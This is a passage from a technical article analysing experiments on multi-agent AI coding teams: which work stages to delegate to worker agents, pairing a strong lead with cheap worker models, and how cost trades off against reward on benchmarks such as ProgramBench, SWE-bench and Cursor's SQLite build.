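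Cohere's results seem to break this rule. The guided Sol agent scored 0.577 alone, well above the threshold, and still gained from a team. The guided Luna agent scored 0.374, below the threshold, and gained less from a team than either Sol or Terra. But Cohere's reward counts partial success. If accuracy means the share of programs an agent rebuilds completely, even the best models are close to zero on ProgramBench, and the rule would leave plenty of room for teams to help. More importantly, Cohere's teams did not have to share one agent's budget. The two studies are compatible if much of the gain in Cohere's study came from the additional spending and not from the division of labor. Vals AI's results also fit that explanation. All its single agents scored far above 45%, and the only clear gain came from a team that cost 2.5 times as much as the agent it beat.

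### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Ten days after the date on Cohere's paper, Anthropic published *Building agents* (2026), in which Diane Sarkis advises companies that have built too many agents to fold many subagents (Anthropic's word for workers) back into the main agent. In Anthropic's comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent with "skills", sets of instructions it loads only when needed, frequently produced better results than a team of subagents, often faster and at lower cost. One unnamed customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier team, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026).

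Many of these teams had grown for reasons unrelated to the work. Each department built its own subagent, until the system resembled the company's organization chart. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service agent, and found that they slowed it down and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

This is Anthropic's account of its customers' experience, not a controlled experiment, and most of it concerns business assistants rather than programming. But it goes against Anthropic's most obvious interest, since Anthropic sells tokens and teams of agents use more of them. It also agrees with the cheapest result in Cohere's table that a customer should improve one agent's instructions before paying for more agents.

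Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent's performance measurably suffers because its context window has filled up, or when the agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. Subagents also suit jobs that can run in parallel, each in a fresh context window that can be discarded afterwards. Anthropic's own research system uses them this way to search for information. According to KIberblick, Anthropic reported in 2025 that this system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks, but cautioned that most programming offers fewer jobs that can truly run in parallel. Exploring an unfamiliar program may be an exception, since workers can study different features at once and the lead agent needs only their reports.

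## Second experiment: which stage of the work to hand over

The full-workflow team in the first experiment used workers to explore the original program, write code and test the result, and it cost six times as much as a single agent. Samway and colleagues then tested which of these stages justified the cost of using workers. They gave three more all-Sol teams the same 200 tasks and told each lead to use its workers at only one stage and do the rest itself.

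### What the lead hands over

In the file converter example, a planning-only lead might have one worker try every option and another feed the program damaged files. The lead would then write and test the converter alone. An implementation-only lead has to decide how the converter's parts will fit together before it assigns any code, so that the workers don't create incompatible designs. One worker might then write the code that reads the old format, and another the code that writes the new one. A verification-only lead writes a complete converter, asks workers to break it, and has to reproduce each fault they report before fixing it.

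Full-workflow guidance combines the three. The lead can also call back workers that already know part of the program, and the blocking lead did so in 38% of its delegations. The leads of the single-stage teams almost never did.

### Planning alone did as well as the full workflow

The table shows the blocking teams, averaged over three runs. The last column uses the single agent with full-workflow guidance as the baseline.

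| Setup | Workers per task | Workers' share of tokens | Reward | Cost per task | Points per $100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 0 | 0% | 0.577 | $0.38 | – |
| Planning-only team | 3.4 | 51% | 0.634 | $1.12 | 3.8 |
| Implementation-only team | 2.1 | 22% | 0.596 | $0.78 | 2.4 |
| Verification-only team | 3.0 | 49% | 0.600 | $1.07 | 1.7 |
| Full-workflow team | 5.0 | 66% | 0.631 | $2.29 | 1.4 |

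The planning-only team matched the full-workflow team's reward at half the cost. Its lead of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between runs. The result was similar for the asynchronous teams, where planning-only scored 0.636 for $1.24 and full-workflow scored 0.632 for $2.55. Planning-only teams were also faster. The blocking one took 4.7 minutes per task, compared with 9.5 for the full-workflow team.

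The verification-only team was poor value compared with the planning-only team, since it cost only five cents less and scored 3.4 points lower. The implementation-only team was the cheapest team, but the planning-only team scored 3.8 points higher for another $0.34 per task, or about 9 cents a point.

The leads chose how many workers to start, so the teams put unequal effort into each stage. The implementation-only lead started about two workers and still produced 78% of the tokens itself, which makes this a fairly mild test of handing over the code. Unequal spending probably doesn't explain planning's advantage, though. The planning team had the best average return of the three single-stage teams despite spending the most, and returns usually diminish as spending rises.

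The benefits of the three stages overlap. The single-stage teams' gains add up to 9.9 points, but the team that used workers at every stage gained only 5.4. A verifier probably discovers some of the same things about the original program that a planner would have discovered earlier.

### Learning what the program does before writing it

Samway and colleagues explain the result by noting that agents have to run the original program to discover how it behaves. Several planners can do this at once, since testing how the converter handles commas doesn't depend on knowing its error messages. The lead can then design the new program around everything they found. If the lead learns about an odd case only from a verifier, it may have to rework finished code.

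To see when the leads actually delegated, the researchers searched the logs of each attempt for the team's first and last commands that wrote source files. They counted the time before the first command as planning, the time between the two as implementation, and the time after the last as verification. They ignored files in temporary folders so that a planner's scratch work would not be mistaken for the start of implementation.

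Planning-only leads made 674 delegation calls per 200 tasks, all before the first edit. Full-workflow leads made 794 calls before the first edit and about 830 more during and after the writing, but didn't reach a higher reward. This is good evidence that the later calls weren't worth making for these teams. It doesn't show that later help is always useless, because the two leads had different prompts and may have planned differently from the start.

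The timing of the calls also shows that the condition names do not cleanly separate the stages. Under implementation-only guidance, 74.7% of the 429 calls came before the first edit. A lead that assigns all the code at once would produce this pattern, because it makes the calls before anyone has written anything. But the researchers say they placed each call by its completion time, and in a blocking team a call returns only when the worker has finished. By then, a worker assigned to write code should have edited a file. Either "completion" here means the moment the lead finished issuing the call, or the search missed many of the workers' edits.

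Sorting calls by when they occurred can undercount verification. Under verification-only guidance, 55% of the 599 calls fell between the first and last edits and so counted as implementation. If a verifier finds a real fault and the lead fixes it, the fix becomes a later edit, which moves the verifier's call into the middle interval. Only calls that led to no further edits stay in the last interval. Timing therefore helps show that planners worked early, but it is a poor measure of how much verification took place.

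### Can a single agent do the exploring?

The timing data show when the workers helped, but not whether the lead needed them at all. In a later experiment, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at a much higher effort setting than Cohere's. A single agent passed 56.4% of the hidden tests on average. Allowing it to start workers added 8.8 percentage points and raised the cost by 275%.

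Lyu and colleagues then went back to a single agent and added one sentence to its instructions, followed by a short reminder about checking. They asked the agent to try all the original program's commands, options and input formats before writing code, record the exact results, and check them all again at the end. This added 6.7 points and raised the cost by only 50%.

Most of the average gain from the extra instruction came from a few tasks. The median gain was 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the team. On one task, a tool for managing database schemas, the single agent went from passing 47% of the tests to passing 75%, close to the team's 77%. The instruction also includes a final check, so the gain cannot be attributed to early exploration alone.

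Even so, it suggests a cheaper alternative to Cohere's planners. Cohere's guided single agent was also told to explore first, but in general terms. Its prompt mentions "available evidence", and the agent has to work out that this means running the original program with every option. A more specific prompt might have achieved part of the planners' 5.7-point gain at a much lower cost.

The advantage may also shrink with newer models. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain from workers on the same hard tasks fell to 2.8 points, and the extra instruction lowered the score by 1.5 points. That model's single agent already worked for 67 minutes before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

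Lyu and colleagues also found that workers helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks than on easier ones, the reverse of Cohere's general pattern. The effort setting may explain the difference. Their single GPT-5.6 Sol agent already passed 76% of the tests on 30 tasks split equally among three difficulty levels, at $5.69 per task, so a team had less to gain on the easy ones. The exception to Cohere's pattern was implementation-only guidance, where teams generally did worst on easy tasks. A small program has little code to divide, and a lead that divides it still has to combine the pieces.

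### Terra teams gained from the later stages

Terra, the middle model, was an exception to the tie between planning-only and full-workflow guidance. Asynchronous all-Terra teams scored 0.545 with full-workflow guidance and 0.515 with planning-only guidance, while blocking teams scored 0.536 and 0.509. Both differences are about three points, which is large compared with the variation between runs.

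The full-workflow teams cost more than twice as much, at $1.08 and $0.94 per task against $0.42 and $0.39. Planning-only guidance therefore still gave Terra the best return per dollar, about 8 points per $100 compared with about 4. A customer who wanted the highest reward from an all-Terra team would still choose the full workflow, but with Sol the extra spending didn't raise the reward.

All-Luna teams showed the same pattern as Sol. They scored 0.425 and 0.428 with planning-only guidance, and 0.402 and 0.404 with the full workflow, which cost more. When Luna workers wrote the code for a Luna lead, the team did worse than a single Luna agent.

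So weaker leads needing more help doesn't fully explain the exception. Terra may be in between, with leads weak enough to need help after planning and workers good enough to provide it, but the researchers did not test this. They concentrated on Sol because they thought a more capable model would show the effects of coordination more clearly, so their finding about planning is less general than it sounds. It also depends on the benchmark, since implementation was the best stage to delegate on Commit0-Lite, where agents start with the file layout.

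### Dividing a budget across phases

Cohere's comparison of four teams is a coarse test of how to divide a budget. Three teams put all their workers' effort into one stage, and in the fourth the lead decided how to divide it. A team with three planners and one verifier might do better than any of the four.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, tried to calculate the division in advance. Their system manages a pipeline that plans a solution, decomposes the plan into subtasks, implements them and refines the result. Before the work starts, a language model estimates how many tokens each phase would need to reach about 50% of its potential quality, and how many to reach about 90%. The system uses these estimates to fit a curve for each phase:

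*f*(*x*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bx*))

Here *x* is the money spent on the phase, *a* is the most the phase can contribute, and *b* determines how quickly its contribution rises to that maximum as spending increases. One version of ZEBRA finds the split with the largest sum of contributions. Another multiplies adjusted contributions, so one very weak phase lowers the whole result.

At the best split, one more cent would add the same amount in every phase that receives money. Suppose planning and checking can each contribute up to 0.5, with *b* = 4 per dollar for planning and *b* = 1 for checking. The customer should spend the first 35 cents entirely on planning. With a full dollar, the customer should spend 48 cents on planning and 52 on checking. If the customer then adds a second dollar, 80 cents of it should go to checking. So planning can start as the best use of money and become a poor one as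 spending grows. Cohere's efficiency figures are averages, so they can't be used to find where that change happens.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested ZEBRA on 150 interview-style programming problems from the APPS benchmark, running each method 15 times on each problem. When they limited the pipeline to half its normal spending, it kept 94.4% of its unlimited score with the multiplying version of ZEBRA, compared with 88.1% when a language model chose the split directly. At 80% of normal spending, it kept 98.1% with the adding version, compared with 94.3%.

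On average, ZEBRA gave 11% of the budget to planning, 14% to decomposing, 24% to implementing and 51% to refining. An APPS problem fully states what the program should do, so planners have no hidden behavior to discover, which may be why this split looks like the opposite of Cohere's result. The refining phase also used GPT-4o, while the other three used the cheaper GPT-4o mini, so the same amount of text took a larger share of the budget. In a three-phase pipeline for answering questions, ZEBRA's average split was 31%, 39% and 30%, and an equal split did just as well.

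A fixed split performed poorly even within APPS. When the researchers applied ZEBRA's average division to every problem, easy problems were unaffected, but medium and hard ones kept 9 to 22 percentage points less of the score they reached without a limit. Cohere gave each team the same stage guidance for all 200 programs, so its averages may hide tasks on which a verifier would have been the better choice.

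The call that produces ZEBRA's estimates is expensive on small jobs. It cost about a third of the half-size budget, and the main results count it separately. A simpler rule divides the money in proportion to what each phase spends without a limit. It came within about one point of ZEBRA's better version, but it requires measuring that spending first. Both rules also need a pipeline with separate phases. Cohere's leads often move back and forth between writing and checking, which would make it harder to set a budget for each.

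### When parallel coding pays

Cohere's weak result for implementation might also reflect how its leads divided the code. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make that division. (This is a different Yang from the one who led the ProgramBench work.) Its system, Co-Coder, starts with a blueprint that a language model writes from the project's requirements. The blueprint lists every file, its functions and the other files it depends on.

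Co-Coder treats the blueprint as a network and looks for groups of files with many links inside the group and few to the outside. Each group goes to one agent. Files that most others depend on get separate treatment, because putting one of them in a group would make that agent a bottleneck. The aim is to minimize

*T* = *W* + *αC*

where *W* is the time taken by the longest chain of work that agents must do in order, *C* measures the dependencies that cross from one agent to another, and *α* sets how much those crossings matter. More agents usually shorten the chain but create more crossings. An agent can start a file only when the files it depends on are ready, so it works from real code instead of guesses about what a colleague will write.

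The researchers compared four methods on 28 Python projects, running each method three times with GPT-5 mini. Ten of the projects come from DevEval and average about three files each, and the other 18 come from CodeProjectEval and average about twelve. All four methods received the same kind of blueprint.

| Method | DevEval: tests passed | DevEval: cost | CodeProjectEval: tests passed | CodeProjectEval: cost |
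|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 56.8% | $0.25 | 20.1% | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | $0.36 | 23.3% | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent teams | 54.1% | $0.23 | 16.3% | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | $0.18 | 34.1% | $0.67 |

Giving each file its own agent raised the cost by 44% on the smaller projects and 60% on the larger ones, for little improvement. Agents that wrote linked files at the same time often made conflicting assumptions about how the files would connect, which then cost money to fix. Claude Code's teams, which divided the work themselves, were fast and cheap but passed fewer tests than the single agent. Co-Coder scored highest on both benchmarks, cost less than the single agent and took about half as long.

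About three quarters of Co-Coder's 11-point gain on DevEval comes from two small projects, one with seven tests and the other with ten. CodeProjectEval is better evidence because it has more projects and usually many more tests in each. Across the 16 CodeProjectEval projects where at least one method passed a test, Co-Coder's advantage over the single agent tended to grow with the number of dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65). Careful division of the work seems to matter most when dependencies make the code hard to divide.

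These results show that parallel coding can improve a program and save money, but under easier conditions than Cohere's. Co-Coder's agents know which files and functions the project needs before they start. Its lead can also run the project's tests and send each failure back to the agent responsible. In Cohere's implementation-only team, the lead alone has to discover the program's behavior and design its structure, and nobody on the team sees the hidden tests.

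A team's advantage also depends on how the benchmark tests the program. Lyu and colleagues compared ProgramBench with NL2Repo, which gives agents a written specification for a Python library and tests each module separately. On NL2Repo, a GPT-5.6 Sol team had passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for the single agent. By the end, the team had passed 70.6% and the single agent 67.7%, but the team cost 3.8 times as much. On ProgramBench the team had no early advantage, because the tests run the whole program and none can pass until an agent writes the file that connects its parts. The team's lead agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agent.

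## Third experiment: cheap workers under a strong lead

In the first two experiments, every worker ran on the same model as its lead, so even a job like listing a program's options cost Sol's prices in an all-Sol team. Samway and colleagues next kept the Sol lead but ran its workers on Luna, a far cheaper but much weaker model.

The lead still chose how many workers to start. Its prompt did not mention which model they ran on or what they cost, and it started about as many Luna workers as it had previously started Sol workers. The table shows results for the asynchronous teams, averaged over three runs.

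| Workers used for | All-Sol team: reward | All-Sol team: cost per task | Sol lead, Luna workers: reward | Sol lead, Luna workers: cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planning only | 0.636 | $1.24 | 0.605 | $0.50 |
| Implementation only | 0.593 | $0.84 | 0.563 | $0.45 |
| Verification only | 0.591 | $1.15 | 0.581 | $0.48 |
| Full workflow | 0.632 | $2.55 | 0.581 | $0.72 |

### Half the gain for a seventh of the added cost

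The guided single Sol agent scored 0.577 for $0.38 per task. With planning-only guidance, the mixed team's share of the all-Sol team's gain over that agent was

(0.605 − 0.577) / (0.636 − 0.577) = 0.028 / 0.059 = 47.5%

and its share of the added cost was

(0.50 − 0.38) / (1.24 − 0.38) = 0.12 / 0.86 ≈ 14%.

Luna planners added 2.8 points at about 4 cents per point. Replacing them with Sol planners added another 3.1 points at about 24 cents per point. The mixed team is therefore the better choice for a customer who would pay 10 cents per point, and the all-Sol team is better for one who would pay 30 cents.

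The 47.5% figure is imprecise because it divides one small difference by another. Given the reported variation between runs, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 37% to 58%, even before allowing for the choice of programs. The result was similar for the blocking teams, where the mixed team achieved 42% of the gain for about 3% of the added cost.

The mixed planning team was also faster than the all-Sol team, taking 3.3 minutes per task rather than 5.1, but the single agent took only 2.5.

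Cheap workers helped even without the long prompt. A blocking Sol lead with Luna workers and minimal guidance scored 0.575 at $0.31 per task, nearly the same reward as the guided single agent for about a fifth less money.

### Why cheap implementers failed under Sol

When Luna workers wrote code for a Sol lead, the team scored 0.563 with an asynchronous lead and 0.564 with a blocking one. Both teams scored below the single agent's 0.577 and cost more. The drop of 1.3 to 1.4 points is small but larger than variation between runs would usually produce. Luna verifiers made little difference, with scores of 0.581 and 0.587.

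Samway and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the workers return. A planner gives the lead information to act on, while an implementer gives it code to integrate. In the file converter example, suppose a Luna planner wrongly reports that the original program drops empty rows. The lead can check this by running that program once. If a Luna implementer makes the same mistake in the code that reads the old format, the lead has to find it by testing code it did not write.

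Replacing Sol workers with Luna lowered scores about equally in planning and implementation, although this explanation suggests that planning teams should lose less. The asynchronous teams lost 3.1 points in planning and 3.0 in implementation, and the blocking teams lost 3.3 and 3.2. In the asynchronous teams, Sol planners had added 5.9 points over the single agent and Sol implementers only 1.6, so after the switch the planning team was still ahead of the single agent, while the implementation team fell behind it.

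The explanation may still be partly right, because the planners did more of their team's work. They produced 39% of the tokens in the asynchronous all-Sol planning team, while implementers produced 20% in theirs. Relative to each role's share of the tokens, the switch therefore lowered reward about twice as much in implementation as in planning. To settle the question, the researchers would have to trace failed tests to the agent that wrote the faulty code, which they do not report doing.

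Using Luna at every stage did not solve the problem either. With full-workflow guidance, Luna verifiers on the mixed team checked the Luna implementers' code for faults. The team scored 0.581 with an asynchronous lead and 0.569 with a blocking one. In both cases it scored lower than the planning-only team and cost more.

Cheap implementers did not lower the reward under a Terra lead. Teams with Luna implementers scored 0.482 under both schedules, compared with 0.471 for the single Terra agent. The paper's general statement that cheap implementers lower reward is therefore too broad. It is unclear why Terra is the exception. A small gap in ability between lead and implementers would not explain it, because Luna implementers lowered the reward even under a Luna lead, where there is no gap.

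### Does a dollar buy thirteen times as much?

Samway and colleagues also write that each dollar spent on Luna planners bought roughly 13 times more reward than a dollar spent on Sol planners. They are comparing two blocking teams. The mixed team earned 51.0 points per $100, and the all-Sol team earned 3.8.

The blocking mixed team scored 0.601 at $0.40 per task, 2.4 points more than the single agent for just over two cents more. Dividing by such a small cost difference makes the efficiency figure very sensitive to changes in cost. If the mixed team had cost one cent more per task, its efficiency would have been about 36 and the ratio about 9 instead of 13; at one cent less, they would have been about 89 and 23. With a Terra lead and Luna planners, the blocking team cost $0.16 per task, the same as the single Terra agent to the nearest cent, so the formula gives no useful number.

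The asynchronous teams allow a steadier comparison because their added costs are larger.

| Asynchronous planning-only team | Points gained | Added cost over 200 tasks | Points per $100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sol lead, Luna workers | 2.8 | $24 | 11.7 |
| All-Sol | 5.9 | $172 | 3.4 |

On these figures, a dollar added to the mixed team bought about 3.4 times as much reward, not 13 times. The same caution applies to the paper's efficiency figure of −12.0 for blocking teams with Luna implementers. That figure comes from a loss of 1.3 points and an added cost of about five cents per task.

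Describing the added money as spent on Luna planners is also misleading. An all-Luna planning team cost only about four cents per task, including its lead, so the Luna planners in a mixed team probably cost two or three cents. That accounts for all the added cost of the blocking team, so its Sol lead must have cost about as much as a Sol agent working alone, perhaps because the workers' reports reduced the exploration it had to do.

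The asynchronous team's added cost was 12 cents, so most of it must have gone to the Sol lead. An asynchronous lead is prompted to explore on its own while the workers run. This seems to have helped very little, since the asynchronous team scored only 0.004 higher than the blocking one. A customer with a Sol lead and Luna planners should probably have the lead wait. Paying about two cents for 2.4 points is a good deal, though the ratio of 13 doesn't reliably measure how good.

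### Testing the lead

The researchers then kept Luna as the workers' model and changed the lead's model. The table compares each asynchronous planning-only team with a guided single agent that uses the same model as the team's lead.

| Lead | Single agent: reward | Single agent: cost | With Luna planners: reward | With Luna planners: cost | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna | 0.374 | $0.01 | 0.425 | $0.04 | 5.1 |
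| Terra | 0.471 | $0.16 | 0.516 | $0.20 | 4.5 |
| Sol | 0.577 | $0.38 | 0.605 | $0.50 | 2.8 |

Samway and colleagues report that replacing the Luna lead with Terra raised the reward by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by a further 15.4%, but the averages in their results table give 21.4% and 17.2%. They do not explain the discrepancy, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that a better lead improves the team.

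Cohere also reports that the Terra lead with Luna workers trailed a Sol agent working alone by 10.3%, or about six points, so the cheap workers did not make up for the weaker lead. But the Terra team cost about half as much as the guided Sol agent and may still suit a customer with a tight budget. A single Sol agent with minimal guidance is a close alternative, scoring 0.521 for $0.24.

The paper presents this as a test of whether a stronger lead can make better use of the same workers. The last column of the table suggests that it can't, at least in planning. Luna planners added 5.1 points to a Luna lead and only 2.8 to a Sol lead. In blocking teams, they added 5.4 points under Luna, 2.5 under Terra and 2.4 under Sol. A likely reason is that a strong lead would have discovered more of the planners' findings by itself.

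Even so, the lead is the better place to spend money on a stronger model. Replacing only the lead of the all-Luna team with Sol added 18.0 points for 46 cents per task. Replacing the workers as well added 3.1 points for another 74 cents. However, the lead of a planning-only team also writes and checks the whole program, so the comparison does not show how much of the 18 points came from better leadership and how much from better programming. A team with a Luna lead and Sol planners would have helped to separate the two, but the researchers did not test one.

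### Cursor's swarms and the SQLite manual

The best-known evidence in favor of cheap implementers comes from Cursor, whose swarms divide the work the other way round, with expensive models planning and cheap models writing the code. In the experiment Lin described in July 2026, Cursor had its swarms build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual, but no internet access and no copy of the original program, its source code or its tests.

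Planners split the goal into parts, and the swarm kept subdividing those parts until each was small enough for one worker. Planners never wrote code, and workers never planned. Cursor tried four mixes of models:

- GPT-5.5 for both planners and workers
- Grok 4.5 for both
- Claude Opus 4.8 for planners and Composer 2.5 for workers
- Claude Fable 5 for planners and Composer 2.5 for workers

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own inexpensive coding model. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol as the expensive model throughout, but Sol's runs went out of control in ways the other models' runs did not, and Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts.

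Cursor ran every mix with both an old and a new version of its harness, because the main purpose was to test the new one. It graded the databases on a suite of millions of queries with known answers, and had never mentioned the suite to the agents. After four hours, the swarms using the new harness scored between 73% and 85%, while those using the old one scored between 11% and 77%. All four swarms using the new harness later reached 100%.

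The costs differed far more than the scores. The swarm that used GPT-5.5 throughout cost $10,565, and the one with Opus planners and Composer workers cost $1,339. Lin gives the workers' share of each bill, and the planners account for the rest.

| Swarm | Planners | Workers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 throughout | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |
| Opus 4.8 planners, Composer 2.5 workers | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |

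About 97% of the saving came from the workers. Lin argues that only a few moments in a large job, such as the initial division of the work and the main design decisions, need an expensive model. After that, cheaper models can follow detailed instructions.

The run planned by Fable cost substantially more than the one planned by Opus, even though the planning itself cost slightly less. Fable costs about twice as much per token as Opus, but it used far fewer tokens to plan. The extra cost came from the workers, which used several times as many tokens under Fable as under Opus. Fable's plans may have left more for the workers to figure out, but each mix was run only once, so the difference could also be chance.

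The experiment is weak evidence that cheap workers are as good as expensive ones. It covers only one program. The scores at four hours also depend partly on strategy, since some swarms built broad foundations first and scored low for hours. The two swarms in the table differ in both their planners and their workers. To measure how much worse Composer workers perform, Cursor would have needed to compare them with Opus workers under the same Opus planner. It ran Opus and Fable on their own, but graded those runs only informally and draws no conclusions about their quality.

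Cursor also sells systems of this kind. In October it released the framework behind its own managed agents, which Lalkaka announced in *Introducing the Agent SDK*. Cursor gains directly if customers use Composer. It also had a part in Grok 4.5, the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceX has since changed Cursor's name to Grok Build, as Smith reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).

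### Why cheap models could write code for Cursor

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cohere found that Luna implementers scored three points lower than Sol implementers and slightly lower than a single Sol agent. The scores of Cursor's four new swarms spanned twelve points after four hours, so a three-point loss would have been impossible to detect. Cursor also compared its mixed swarms with other swarms but not formally with a single agent, so we can't tell from the published scores whether Opus alone would have built a slightly better database.

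Composer is also probably a stronger worker than Luna. DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer as a rival to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at a fraction of the price, and reports that it ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Luna scored 20 points lower than Sol when both worked alone. Cursor may therefore have saved money because Composer is unusually good for its price, not because weak models in general can write code under a strong planner.

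The specification matters too. SQLite's manual describes the behavior the agents had to reproduce, so a planner could give a worker precise instructions without any experiments. In Cohere's implementation-only teams, the workers' assignments left out anything the lead had failed to discover about the original program.

Cursor's code also went through much more review. Some reviewers read a worker's full history, while others read only its output or the codebase. Cursor also tried reviewers running on different models, on the theory that they would miss different things. Lin suspects this was a major reason for the quality of the runs. Cohere's implementation-only leads checked the result alone, and the Luna verifiers in the mixed full-workflow team may have missed the same problems as the Luna implementers.

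Cursor's own harnesses differed greatly in how well they handled conflicting edits. Agents in the old Grok swarm ran into more than 70,000 conflicts within two hours, and Cursor paused it. The new Grok swarm had fewer than a thousand in four hours, after Cursor added a neutral agent to resolve conflicts and a way to break up files that had grown too large. Conflict handling probably doesn't explain Cohere's result, though, since Cohere's leads started only about two implementers per task.

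The size of the job may matter most. The Opus and Composer swarm spent about 3,000 times as much on one program as Cohere's team with Luna implementers did. Over many hours, other agents can find and repair a cheap worker's mistakes, and all four mixes eventually passed every test, while Cohere's team finished in three and a half minutes. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

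### Cheap models fixing bugs

Two smaller studies also had one model plan and another write the code, but on much shorter jobs. Both used SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real problem reports from Python projects. For each report, the agent has to change the project's existing code so that its tests pass.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tests a system called ManagerWorker on 200 tasks. The manager is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the worker is the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The manager can only read and write text. It sends workers to investigate the code, writes a plan from their reports, and reviews the worker's changes for up to three rounds.

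| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Sonnet manager, GPT-5-mini worker | 62% |
| Sonnet alone | 60% |
| Sonnet only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% |

The difference between 62% and 60% is only four tasks, so the pair seems to have done about as well as Sonnet alone. Based on typical sessions rather than measured bills, Liu estimates that the pair used about 6,600 Sonnet tokens per task instead of 30,000, plus about 60,000 tokens from the cheap model.

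Reviewing alone added just two points, so most of the benefit came from investigating and planning before the worker changed any code. The manager also had to be strong. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 42% with a second GPT-5-mini as its manager and 44% alone.

The way the manager instructed the worker also affected the results. On the same 50 tasks, the pair solved 52% when the worker always had to follow the plan exactly and 54% when it could always use its own judgment. The pair solved 64% when the worker could use its own judgment on the first attempt and then received exact corrections. Cohere's implementers rarely had a second attempt, so giving them one with exact corrections may be an easy way to improve their results.

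Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested many more combinations in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*. They used a system called AgentCARD, in which one model writes a plan and another, the executor, carries it out. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks solved by each planner-executor pair drawn from four models.

| Planner | GPT-5.4 as executor | Opus 4.6 as executor | MiniMax-M2.7 as executor | GLM-5.1 as executor |
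|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 44.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 66.4% | 60.1% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1% | 49.1% | 20.2% | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 65.8% | 54.7% | 68.0% |

The best pair used GPT-5.4 as the planner and MiniMax, the cheapest of the four models, to write the code. It solved 76.2% of the tasks, eight percentage points more than any model paired with itself, at about two cents per task. MiniMax solved only 20.2% when it also did the planning.

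Jiang and colleagues put the best pair's advantage at 44 points and the disadvantage of Opus planning for GLM at 36. These figures compare each pair with a mixture of its two models' single-model teams at the same cost. Against the best single-model team available at that cost, the advantage shrinks to 8 points, while the disadvantage stays at 36.

Cheap workers also saved money on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, where Opus with a small open model as its executor did as well as Opus paired with itself, at a twelfth of the cost. The executor usually accounts for most of the cost, with a median of six times the planner's, because it keeps rereading the results of its own commands. In Cohere's mixed planning team, the expensive lead did this rereading, which limited how much cheap workers could save.

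The best role for a strong model also varied by field. On a test of clinical record systems, replacing a small Qwen model with a larger one raised the score by an average of 29 points in the planner's role and 3 in the executor's. On questions about financial documents, the same change raised the score by 34 points in the executor's role and lowered it by 6 in the planner's.

A more expensive model was not always a better planner. GLM solved 72.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, but only 32.0% with plans from Opus, the most expensive of the four models.

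## Fourth experiment: from two to sixteen workers, and where the 70% comes from

In the third experiment, the lead chose how many workers to start, and a Sol lead with Luna planners usually chose three or four. In the fourth, Samway and colleagues fixed the number. They gave a Sol lead 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers and told it to use them only for planning, only for implementation or only for verification. All the teams were asynchronous, and each ran once on the 200 ProgramBench tasks. One of them is the 17-agent team in the study's best-known result.

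### More planners kept helping

The team's reward was 3.2% above the guided single Sol agent's 0.577 with two Luna planners (about 0.595) and 7.1% above it with sixteen (about 0.618). When the workers were implementers or verifiers instead, the team improved between two and four workers but not beyond four.

| Workers used for | Team sizes compared | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
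| Planning | 2 and 16 | +2.2 | +1.0 to +3.5 |
| Implementation | 4 and 16 | −1.5 | −3.4 to +0.4 |
| Verification | 4 and 16 | −1.1 | −2.6 to +0.3 |

Having only one run per team matters less here because the researchers compared the two sizes program by program, so luck on individual programs already widens the intervals. The gain from planners is therefore probably real. The other two intervals include zero, so extra implementers and verifiers may have had no effect or lowered the score by a few points, but they are unlikely to have helped much.

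The table makes implementers and verifiers look slightly worse than it should, because their rows start at four workers, the size at which they scored highest. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so some decline from it is likely even if team size makes no difference. Both changes would have looked better if these rows had started at two workers, as the planning row does.

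Planners also brought diminishing returns. The first two added about 1.8 points to the single agent's score, and the next fourteen added 2.2.

### What the extra workers did

To find out why the stages differed, the researchers searched the agents' commands and reports. Each planner ran the original program about seven times, regardless of team size. Two planners ran it 15 times in total and sixteen ran it 109 times, while the text of their reports grew from 17,000 to 75,000 characters. The reports had fewer words in common as the team grew, which suggests that the planners were not mostly repeating each other's work. In the file converter example, a team of two might have one planner for all the input formats, while a team of sixteen can have a planner that uses all seven of its runs on dates.

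The Sol lead still wrote nearly all the code, so it could combine everything the planners found in one design. But seven times as many runs only slightly more than doubled the gain over a single agent. Better planners helped more than additional ones. The three or four Sol planners in the asynchronous all-Sol team added 5.9 points, compared with 4.1 for sixteen Luna planners.

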